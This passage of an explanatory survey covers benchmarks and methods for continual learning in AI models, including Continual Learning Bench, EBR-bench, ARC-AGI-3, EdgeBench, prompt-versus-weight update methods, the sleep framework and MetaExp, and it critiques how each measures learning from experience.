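If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1.0, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. The measure has a precedent in education research.

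A system that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also has a normalised gain of 25%, although its raw improvement is only a sixth as large. Its normalised gain is much more sensitive to noise. If scores vary by 0.02 from run to run, that variation is 20% of its remaining room for improvement, compared with about 3% for the weaker system.

Gain measures how much a system learned but not how well it performs, so Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward. This replaces the system's own stateless score with a fixed reference, the score of GPT-5.4 answering each problem afresh.

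### Six tasks with something to discover

We can learn little about a system from a gain near zero if the problems have nothing in common. For Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues accepted only tasks that leave room for improvement, share a structure that a model could not know from pretraining, and give feedback from which a system could learn that structure. They built the sequences from scratch because the problems in most benchmarks are independent by design. Two or three experts in the field then reviewed each task.

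| Task | Problems | What a system can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where the core code is and how to run the tests | A second software project replaces the first |
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | Cryptic column names and inconsistent units | A migration alters the database after question 20 |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | The full set of channels, including those silent at the moment | New channels appear in stages |
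| Cohort Studies | 20 datasets on an invented disease | Which patient traits predict survival | Each study uses its own variables and a biased sample |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Opponents change, and two of them return |
| Sales Prediction | 12 forecasts | Growth rates for groups of products | The one store with visible data rotates |

In Database Exploration, a system may run up to 15 trial queries before answering. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the query budget used, and a wrong one scores zero. A system that remembers that the electronics tables begin with "g2" and store prices in cents can answer later questions with one query. A migration then adds a new price column and leaves the outdated one in place, so a system that relies on its old notes will get wrong answers without any error message. In some other tasks, the rules only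 seem to change. For example, the radio channels stay the same throughout, but the system can observe more of them over time.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and software. The simplest software, which they call ICL, keeps the full history in the context. The others were a notepad that the model rewrites, Mem0 (which retrieves the ten most relevant stored memories), ACE with its itemised playbook, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which compact long conversations into summaries. They ran each combination five times, except those with Codex, which they mostly ran once.

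The full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%, and cost $30.40 for a run through all six tasks. Claude Code with the same model gained 23.9%. ACE with GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% and cost the most, $62.80. The full history with Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% for $7.60. The following breakdown gives the published gain on each task as a percentage of the largest possible gain over the stateless score.

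| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales Prediction | 71 | 65 | 75 | 57 | 13 |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 24 | 35 | 23 | 38 | 0 |
| Database Exploration | 25 | 44 | 11 | 24 | 7 |
| Codebase Adaptation | 23 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 18 |
| Cohort Studies | 7 | −13 | 16 | −2 | 13 |
| Exploitable Poker | 3 | 7 | −25 | −4 | 0 |
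| Average | 25.4 | 23.9 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 8.6 |

Sales Prediction accounts for almost half of the leader's average, which would be about 16% without it. The leader learned almost nothing in poker, although there was much to learn. A simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy wins 9.49 big blinds (the standard bet) per hand, while the best system won about 2.9. Sonnet did much worse with the notepad, winning 115 big blinds over the 120 hands when it could read its own notes and 317 when it played each hand afresh.

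Gain should be reported alongside reward, because a system can improve a lot and still perform poorly. On the Cohort Studies task, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest reward. Its predictions were worse than a naive guess even with the notes, and worse still without them.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it did outperform ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched its 20.2% gain. The sequences are also fairly short, which favours a method that discards nothing. The results might differ for an assistant that worked for a year, which would fill any context window.

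The order of the first few systems is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. These margins are also probably too narrow, because each system's stateless baseline ran only once per task. The margin given for each gain is the same as for the corresponding reward, so it leaves out any noise in the baseline. That noise could be large in poker, where GPT-5.4's stateless total ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds depending on the software around it.

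Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late 2026, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures differ slightly from the paper's, with full-history Sonnet and Claude Code tied at 24.1% and ACE at 7.7%. The leaderboard lacks the models that did best on other benchmarks that autumn, so its results are current only as of spring 2026.

### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

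Two systems can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly to each new situation and forget it afterwards, while another adapts slowly but keeps what it knows. Researchers call the ability to take in new information plasticity and the ability to retain old information stability. Asawa and colleagues measure both by splitting the gain at the points where a task changes. The first problem after each change goes into a set B, where the system has only its earlier experience to draw on. All the other problems go into a set W. Then

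ĝ(stability) = f_B × (average stateful − average stateless, both over B) / (maximum − average stateless)

ĝ(plasticity) = f_W × (average stateful − average stateless, both over W) / (maximum − average stateless)

where f_B and f_W are the shares of problems in each set, and the denominator is the same as before. The two parts add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose the system with the 25% gain read ten invoices, five from one supplier and then five from another. On the first invoice from each supplier, it averaged 0.45 with its history and 0.40 without. On the other eight, it averaged 0.575 with its history and 0.40 without. Stability is then 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.60, or about 2%, and plasticity is 0.8 × 0.175 / 0.60, or about 23%. Almost all of what the system learned was specific to the supplier whose invoices it was reading.

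Asawa and colleagues found that Sonnet with a notepad learned most stably but was slower to adapt to new information. The full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, which suggests that they learned each stage by repeated exposure and performed worse when the stage changed.

The definition may partly explain that last result. In Database Exploration, the set B contains only 2 of the 40 questions, and one of them is the first problem, on which no system has any history, so a low stability score is hard to avoid on such a task. The definition also counts old knowledge as plasticity if it first proves useful on the third hand against a returning poker opponent.

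The transcripts are easier to interpret. In Sales Prediction, one agent decided its last forecast for New York had been too high and predicted flat sales of about 230 king-size bed frames a year. After the next score, it decided this forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Years of earlier data pointed to a steady trend, but the agent followed the latest feedback each time. In Cohort Studies, an agent had seen earlier studies that measured family history and education. When a new study left these variables out, the agent dismissed the 28 patient groups that depended on them as belonging to a different study and gave all 28 the same survival figures.

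Every system in these tests kept its experience as text. The benchmark's rules allow any learning mechanism, but Asawa and colleagues did not evaluate test-time training or any other method that changes the weights. They invite others to submit such systems. The results therefore do not show whether a LoRA trained on the first twenty database questions would beat a full history of them.

### Practising a board game

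The tasks in Continual Learning Bench reward knowledge of particular facts, such as a column name. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research institute Epoch AI, tests whether a model can get better at a skill. Models replay part of a board game in which a player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. A playthrough offers 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model gets ten playthroughs, and its score is the better of the last two. Its context fills up several times per playthrough, and each time the software compacts it into a summary. The model can preserve specific information across these compactions only by writing notes.

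Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Over 30 playthroughs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Much of the trouble was tactical. Threats in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds a day. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst and they could have used most of their playthroughs to experiment.

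Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with an experienced player's advice, but they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The models still played badly with good notes, so poor notes were only part of the problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

A flat curve lacks a control, just as a rising one does. At the end of July, Epoch AI added a learning score, which compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result in a separate run of two, where the prompt tells it to score as high as possible immediately. Each result is the better of two playthroughs, so neither side gets more chances at a high score. The second playthrough of the short run can benefit from the first, so the learning score measures what eight further playthroughs add.

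At first the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from ten playthroughs instead of two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Epoch AI attributes the change to better note-taking. It also tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they added little. In the newest analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's five objectives, unless its gain was confined to the one setting. Either way, July's conclusion that models do not improve with practice at this game held for less than half a year.

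The human comparison comes from 15 people whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own networks in July and August. Two dropped out. The others played through a text interface under nearly the same rules as the models, for $30 an hour plus a bonus of up to 50% for high scores, and the best reached all 21 objectives. Because people cannot be made to forget eight playthroughs, Epoch AI measures human learning as the difference between the first two playthroughs and the last two. This could overstate human learning, because the first two did not count and people might have used them to experiment, although Epoch AI saw no one deliberately waste them. It could also understate it, because some participants already knew the game and had less left to learn. The claim "almost as much as humans" therefore compares two somewhat different quantities, and the human one is based on only 13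 people.

### One card and one setting

In September, GPT-6 Astra did far better on EBR-bench than any earlier model. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (October 2026), it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, which let it bypass most of the game's problems with travel and lost cards. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card and scored Astra and three other recent models again. Tests on several models suggested that the ban made no significant difference to any model except Astra, so the older scores stayed on the leaderboard.

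Epoch AI reasonably wanted to measure general skill at the game rather than whether a model finds one trick, but finding a trick and using it from then on is also a way of learning from experience. Astra's perfect scores don't show whether this happened. Astra may have recognised the card's power when it first read the card list, which would be prior ability, or it may have discovered the combination in its fifth playthrough and written it down, which would be the learning the benchmark was designed to detect. Only a comparison with the short runs can distinguish these two cases.

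The score also depends on when the software compacts the context. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of each model's window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives) and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.4 points. A setting unrelated to the weights could thus change a score by as much as most models gained from practice in October. Epoch AI at first reported the better of the two results for each model. It now uses 250,000 tokens for all models except the Fable series, for which it uses 90% of the window.

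An outside auditor, Generality Labs, reviewed the benchmark's first version in July at Epoch AI's request. It praised the game as a test but judged that the set-up weakened the benchmark by keeping models from showing what they could do. Its main suggestion was to run models without notes or without compaction, to isolate what each contributes. Epoch AI considered this impractical because models compact several times within one playthrough, and offered the learning score as an approximation.

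Epoch AI declined most of the auditor's other suggestions. The auditor had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes, and proposed that the software regularly make them reorganise the notes. Epoch AI replied that keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure, and gave the same answer to a proposal to warn agents before each compaction. The auditor also wanted one compaction method for every model. Epoch AI found this persuasive but kept each provider's own method, since that is what people use in practice. It accepts that the benchmark probably does not show the most that models could learn. Epoch AI's version would suit an office that plans to use a model as it comes, while the auditor's would suit a researcher who asks what frozen models can learn at best.

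### Benchmarks without a stateless run

ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent must work out what its actions do and what the goal is, and then complete a series of levels. ARC Prize compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the median among the people who completed that level, out of a pool of about 500. An agent that needs few actions has learned the rules from little experience. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in its best configuration and, in a similar one, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

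The benchmark has no run in which the agent forgets each level before the next, so it does not measure how much the agent gains from experience. Its use of new games rules out prior knowledge of a game's particular rules but not general experience with games, which helps a model guess that a moving patrol is dangerous. Such experience helps people too, so the human baseline partly accounts for it. A score near 100% is good evidence that a model can work out new rules within one game, but it does not show whether playing one game makes the model better at another.

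Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026), from the AI arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, measures improvement within a single long task. It has 134 tasks, such as designing a processor or writing a machine-checked proof, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours while they receive feedback on what they submit. The benchmark records the best score so far. Averaged over all tasks, the curves closely follow

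S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max the level that the curve approaches and t_mid the time at which it reaches half of that. Doubao explains this with a model in which each thing an agent works out makes related things easier to reach.

However, a best-so-far score can only rise, and it rises even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose that an agent makes independent attempts whose scores fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The expected best score after N attempts is

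N / (N + 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/N)

which is 0.5 after one attempt, 0.67 after two and 0.91 after ten. This is exactly Doubao's formula, with S_max, t_mid and β all equal to 1 and attempts in place of time. The shape of the curve therefore cannot tell learning apart from sampling.

Other evidence from EdgeBench does point to learning. In one run, GPT-5.5 raised its score for reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from 42.8 to 67.0. It built a working pipeline, broke the remaining error into parts, found which part mattered most and fixed it without changing the rest. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points, but the improvements built on one another, which independent attempts could not do.

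Doubao also reports that learning speed roughly doubles every three months. It chose 18 tasks on which models start from similar scores, to reduce the effect of prior knowledge, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. This is sensible, but models with the same first score may still differ in the quality of their tenth independent attempt, and a faster model fits more attempts into two hours. A control with an equal number of fresh attempts, like the one Yu and colleagues used for programming problems, would show how much of the speed-up is due to learning.

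| Benchmark | Source of experience | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | 12 to 120 related problems | The same system with and without its history |
| EBR-bench learning score | Ten playthroughs of one game | A run of ten playthroughs and a run of two |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The levels of one unfamiliar game | The agent's number of actions and a typical person's |
| EdgeBench | Twelve or more hours on one task | The best score at different times in one run |

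### The model or the software around it

Any benchmark of this kind tests the model together with the software that stores and returns its experience. On ARC-AGI-3, that software can change scores substantially. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every provider, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second set-up uses the provider's own features. For OpenAI's Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compact longer conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the second. When set to reason only briefly, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The gap remained in November 2026, when ARC Prize recorded 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

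OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize now reports both figures because the standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while the provider's set-up shows what that provider's customers can get. Neither measures the model alone, since the standard set-up is also software and suits some models better than others.

Continual Learning Bench gives a rough estimate of how much the model and the software each contribute. With the software fixed to the full history, the normalised gain ranged from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6. With the model fixed to GPT-5.4, it ranged from 7.8% with the notepad to 20.2% with Mem0. The gain therefore varied by 19 percentage points across models and 12 across software. The best software also depends on the model. On EBR-bench, early compaction helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Fable 5, so a ranking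 of models under one setting partly reflects how well that setting suits each model.

Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model's weights fixed and adds tools, skills and specialist agents in stages. Some of the tested agents then failed at tasks they had solved with fewer of these additions, and in the worst case the benchmark's measure of retained ability fell by 34.7%. Someone who only compared scores before and after such an expansion might conclude that the model had forgotten something, even though its weights had not changed.

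The office can separate the effect of the notes from that of the provider's update if it keeps a set of invoices and runs them four ways, with the old and the new model, each with and without the notes. Suppose the old model reads 60% of them correctly without notes and 70% with them, and the new one 78% and 80%. Most of the rise from 60% to 80% then came from the provider's update. The notes add ten points to the old model's accuracy and two to the new one's.

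## Which kinds of change can a frozen model keep up with?

The accounts office's notes would help less if its work kept changing. It might start handling contracts as well as invoices, suppliers might move their bank accounts, and the signs of a late payer might shift from year to year. The model's own actions also change things, such as when it renames a folder. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, tests these four kinds of change with one procedure to compare methods that rewrite text with methods that change weights. Most of its experiments use Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off.

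| Method | What it changes | What it carries into the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt | The best prompt so far |
| ACE | A playbook of notes | The playbook |
| SFT (ordinary fine-tuning) | All the weights | The weights |
| SDFT | All the weights, with a pull towards the previous version's answers | The weights |
| GRPO | All the weights, by rewarding answers that beat the model's other attempts | The weights |
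| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the better of the model's own answers | The weights |
| Cartridges | A trained block of vectors that stands in for a long text | Nothing directly, since each stage trains a new block |
| In-Place TTT | Some weights, temporarily, during each input | None of the temporary changes |

### Forward and backward transfer

Each method learns from stages in a fixed order. After every stage, the researchers test it on all the stages, including later ones. The results form a matrix in which Rᵢⱼ is the accuracy on stage j after learning from the first i stages. Row 0 gives the original model's accuracy. The table shows an invented example with three kinds of document.

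| After learning | Invoices | Contracts | Tax forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Invoices | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Contracts | 60% | 85% | 40% |
| Tax forms | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Backward transfer measures what later learning did to earlier skills. For K stages it is

BWT = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (R_K,k − R_k,k), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

In the example, invoices fell from 80% to 50% and contracts from 85% to 75%, so backward transfer is (−30 − 10)/2 = −20 points. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages helped with a stage before the system had learned from it:

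FWT = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (R_k−1,k − R_0,k), summed over k = 2 to K

Just before the contracts stage, the system scored 55% on contracts, against 50% for the original model. Just before the tax forms stage, it scored 40% on tax forms, against 30%. Forward transfer is the average of these two gains, (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points. Like the gain on Continual Learning Bench, it subtracts what the model could do without any experience. The final row alone doesn't show either effect, since a system can finish with a good average after forgetting half of what it learned.

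### New domains

The first test moved the model through three unrelated tasks, with 500 training examples for each: ToolUse (calling software tools), FinQA (calculations from financial reports) and SciKE-Bio (multiple-choice biology). GEPA gained almost 40 points on FinQA during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern but was somewhat more stable. Only SDFT finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

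Much of GEPA's forgetting happens because it keeps one prompt and rewrites it for the current task, without testing during the biology stage whether the new wording still works for finance. The scoring makes this worse, because each task has its own answer format and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. A prompt tuned to biology's single-letter answers could therefore fail finance questions because of formatting alone.

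*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a frozen model that has several prompts. Its method, EFRE, revises a prompt for the new task and checks the revision on up to 20 recent examples that the old version had handled. It accepts the revision only if the prompt keeps at least 90% of its earlier score on them. Otherwise it tries to adapt another prompt, and if none can be adapted, it writes a new one. When a question arrives, a language model reads the prompts and picks one.

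| Qwen3-8B | Gain on FinQA in its own stage | Gain on biology in its own stage | Average change on earlier tasks during biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +30.5 | +4.6 | −11.8 |
| GRPO | +39.5 | +20.6 | −8.3 |
| EFRE | +44.6 | +19.5 | −0.3 |

GPT-5.6-Luna, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, wrote EFRE's prompts for this table. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own prompts, EFRE's final average was 58.75, still higher than GRPO's. Choosing the right prompt remains a weak point. If EFRE had always picked the best available prompt, its biology gain would have been about 24 points instead of 19.5.

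Liu and colleagues also ran the stream with GPT-5.6-Luna as the frozen model. It finished at 73.8% on FinQA with EFRE, but only 46.2% with GEPA and 47.3% with ACE. Forgetting in a single prompt therefore affects larger models too, but it can be avoided without changing any weights, at least when the tasks are as easy to tell apart as biology and finance.

### Changed facts

For the second test, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed between them. The system received 500 changed facts at each of three stages. The researchers tested it on 50 changed facts and a fixed set of 50 unchanged ones, and measured the share of answers that sufficiently matched the reference.

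GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It selected prompts only for their performance on changed facts, so the selection did not penalize this drop. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that change weights, averaging 1.6 points above the original model on changed facts without losing the unchanged ones.

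These differences are small. GEPA's loss on unchanged facts is three out of 50. The paper also lists only one held-out set of changed facts per stage, so GEPA may have selected its prompts using the same facts it was later tested on.

A cleaner version of the test in the appendix weakens the conclusion further. Many of the "changed" facts came from formatting or similar edits, so the researchers filtered these out. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. In this version, SDFT and SDPO no longer lost unchanged facts, and most methods scored about the same as the original model on changed ones. The only exceptions the researchers name are SDPO and GRPO, which reached about 0.22 in the last stage. The apparent conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones therefore came largely from noisy data.

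None of the eight methods looks up the current article when a question arrives, so the test gives little evidence about frozen models that can search. Retrieval is the obvious way for a frozen model to handle a changed fact. An office would store a supplier's new bank details in a database and look them up, rather than rewrite one general prompt after every change. In the experiments on single facts, models drew better conclusions from text in the prompt than from fine-tuning, which suggests that retrieval would have beaten every score in this test.

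### Noisy trends

The third test asks the model to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. The system learned from the reports one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Some patterns in how firms describe risk may last, while others stop predicting prices when the market changes. The original model was right about half the time.

Prompt methods failed on future years. ACE's notes fitted past years better than GEPA's prompt, but helped no more with later years. GEPA added generic advice on financial analysis, and its prompt earned less than the original in a trading simulation. GRPO also got worse, probably because a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, so the reward can reinforce bad reasoning. SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years and reached about 62% on future years.

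That 62% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last future year, 2020, has only 50 test reports, and random guessing would get 31 or more right about 6% of the time. With eight methods tested over several years, one such result is unsurprising. Oddly, SDFT was also more accurate on unseen years than on years it had trained on. A model that leaned towards "up" or "down" would do well in any year when most shares moved that way. Cartridges was steadier, at 55% to 58% on both past and future years, which may be more credible evidence of a small lasting signal.

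### Changes the model makes itself

The last test uses chains of actions in a copy of Gmail. The agent might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a particular email, so each step depends on the result of the previous one. A program checks the state of the app and counts the chain as a success only if every step succeeded.

Here a text playbook from ACE raised Qwen3-32B's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and it helped at every length from one step to ten. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains and from zero to 20.0% on five-step ones. These results do not show which approach is better, because the models differ in size and the smaller one was trained on many more runs (612 to 2,299 successful ones per chain length). The playbook's test may also have been easier than it seems,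 because the playbook was built from about 25 to 30 chains and the researchers report no held-out set for it.

Success still fell towards zero on ten-step chains. A context window large enough to hold the whole history doesn't ensure that a model can use it. The researchers also ran three other frozen models without any learning, and the one with the largest window held up worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can read a million tokens, completed 47% of single steps but 7% of three-step chains. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose window is an eighth the size, went from 70% to 30%.

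### What one small model can show

The researchers warn that the methods may rank differently with larger models or with models that reason before answering. This matters for a frozen model because the same weights have to solve the task, recognise what went wrong, write the lesson and apply it later. On FiNER, for instance, using ACE without correct answers hurt DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped GPT-5.1.

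The set-up also put weight updates at a disadvantage. The four methods that update all the weights made about 16 gradient steps per stage, and SFT mostly used a learning rate a tenth as large as the others because a higher one made the model collapse. That is very little training compared with the 40,000 documents Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single false fact. The comparison is therefore a fair test for an office that wants quick, cheap updates, but it does not show how well a frozen model or a thoroughly retrained one could do.

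No method seems to have done best in every case. GEPA adapted fastest to changed facts but was also among the fastest to lose performance on an old task. SDFT was the most stable across domains. GRPO kept up with changed facts but not with share prices.

### Quick lessons in text, slow ones in weights

If text adapts quickly and weights hold general skills, a system could use both. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes Fast-Slow Training, which alternates between improving the prompt and improving the weights. Each cycle begins with GEPA, in which the current model attempts a batch of upcoming problems and another, frozen model reads the attempts and their errors and proposes better prompts. GEPA returns four or eight prompts that suit different kinds of problem. The model then goes through six steps of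 reinforcement learning, answering each problem several times under each prompt, and its weights shift towards the answers that scored above average. The next cycle starts with the updated model.

Text is useful here because a written error report carries much more information than a right-or-wrong reward, which gives only one bit per attempt. In a puzzle about finding a path through a network, the original model almost never succeeded, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward, and its success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. Fast-Slow Training began to improve after about 50 steps because GEPA could identify where a path had failed and add advice about it to the prompt.

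The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, or for a related model on mathematics. The two middle columns show ceilings that Tiwari and colleagues estimated by fitting curves to the training results.

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Fast-Slow Training | Training steps to match reinforcement learning's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (CodeIO) | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3 times fewer |
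| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times fewer |
| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer-hard) | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3 times fewer |

The researchers then measured the contributions of the prompts and the weights separately. On HoVer-hard, the new prompts with the old weights scored 10.6%, the new weights with the old prompt scored 11.6%, and the new prompts and weights together scored 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%. This may be partly because the starting model was poor at following instructions and so could not make much use of a better prompt.

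Fast-Slow Training also handled changing tasks better than reinforcement learning alone. In one run, the task switched every 200 steps, from claim checking to program outputs to physics. During the second stage, reinforcement learning alone improved from 18.5% to 21.1%, whereas Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%. One likely reason is that Fast-Slow Training had changed the weights less, because the prompt can hold what is specific to a task. For the same score, its output probabilities differed from the original model's by up to 70% less, measured by KL divergence.

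This is still training, with automatic scoring and many thousands of attempts, and it doesn't show how an assistant should learn from a few corrections in daily use.

### Moving lessons from context to weights

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google framework for moving information from context into weights. It replaces the single fixed network in each layer with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block might update every 1,000 steps and a slower one every 10,000. The fast block picks up new material quickly but loses it at its next updates, so the system needs to copy that material somewhere safer first.

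That copying happens in a "sleep" phase, when the model receives no new input. Suppose a fast block has learned that a supplier writes dates day-first and is about to update.

1. The software computes the fast block's next weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and trains only those, until the model with the fast block's next weights gives nearly the same outputs as the model did before.
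3. It applies the update and clears the small add-ons that the fast block had gathered in earlier sleep phases.

The date rule is now stored in the slower block. The older weights there have not changed, which protects what they already stored, but the block grows. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice texts. The software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on each text and rewards the model for texts that made the copy better at a task.

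In the test of new facts, the model had to answer questions about passages it had learned from but could no longer see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after learning from one passage or from 200 at once. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training data.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
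| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the self-written practice texts, which fits the finding that fine-tuning works better on facts when the data also state their consequences. The sleep framework adds two to three points to SEAL. However, the answers in this dataset are phrases from the passages, so a frozen model that could retrieve the right passage would probably do much better than 49%.

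Better evidence for the framework comes from tests on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model had not seen in training. A model that learned them one after the other in its context lost most of its ability to translate, while a version with three levels of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Fine-tuning did worse than learning in context on at least one of the two languages. On a set of only eight ARC puzzles, the framework solved 80% and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of less than one puzzle.

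Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents the method as a way for models to keep learning facts after release. The published experiments use small models and do not yet show that it works on a deployed assistant over months.

### Training a model once to learn from experience

Developers could train a model to take better notes and then freeze it, instead of moving each lesson into the weights. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *MetaExp* with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized open model. They generated 1,000 families of five tasks each. In half, the tasks share unfamiliar software tools but have different data and requests. In the other half, they share a hidden procedure but differ in subject, tools and data. Notes from one task can therefore help with the next, but copying the earlier solution cannot.

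A stronger model, GLM-5.2, worked through each family of tasks from easy to hard. It started without notes, received automatic feedback after each task and edited its notes, a set of written skills, before the next one. A few unrelated tasks in each series gave it practice at ignoring irrelevant notes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 4,956 successful records, then discarded the notes, leaving the habit of writing and using notes in Qwen's weights.

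The model's weights stayed fixed, and it started with an empty store on benchmarks it had not been trained on. It practised on 20 or 40 tasks, one at a time, and the researchers tested it on separate tasks after various amounts of practice.

| Benchmark | Model | Without notes | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Original Qwen | 68.9% | 66.7% | −2.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench | MetaExp | 65.0% | 73.5% | +8.5 |
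| SpreadsheetBench | MetaExp, related subjects removed from training | 62.7% | 72.0% | +9.3 |
| AutomationBench (office software) | MetaExp | 14.5% | 29.3% | +14.8 |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | MetaExp | 12.2% | 14.0% | +1.8 |

The original Qwen got worse with its own notes on SpreadsheetBench, as weak note-keepers did in earlier experiments. MetaExp improved, and it improved just as much when the researchers removed finance, software and IT tasks from its training data, so the ability probably does not depend on training on similar tasks. On AutomationBench, MetaExp gained about twice as much as the original model. It also made better use of notes written by people, passing 62.1% of SkillsBench tasks, compared with 47.1% for the original model.

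Training lowered MetaExp's score without notes on SpreadsheetBench by about four points, so some of the gain only recovers that loss. Its final score of 73.5% is 4.6 points above the original model's best score there, with or without notes. Scores also varied by several points across the three runs.

Transfer was weakest on APEX-Agents, which covers law, management consulting and investment banking. MetaExp gained 2.8 points in law and 5.0 in consulting, but lost 2.5 in investment banking, where the original model gained 3.7. Li and colleagues found that some of MetaExp's notes drew too general a rule from one case and led to wrong answers on tasks the model would otherwise have got right. On SpreadsheetBench, GLM-5.2 scored 88.3% without any notes, so using a stronger model helped far more than 40 rounds of practice.

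### Is text enough?

Researchers and executives disagree about whether frozen models with good notes can do most of what people mean by learning on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more hopeful that August.

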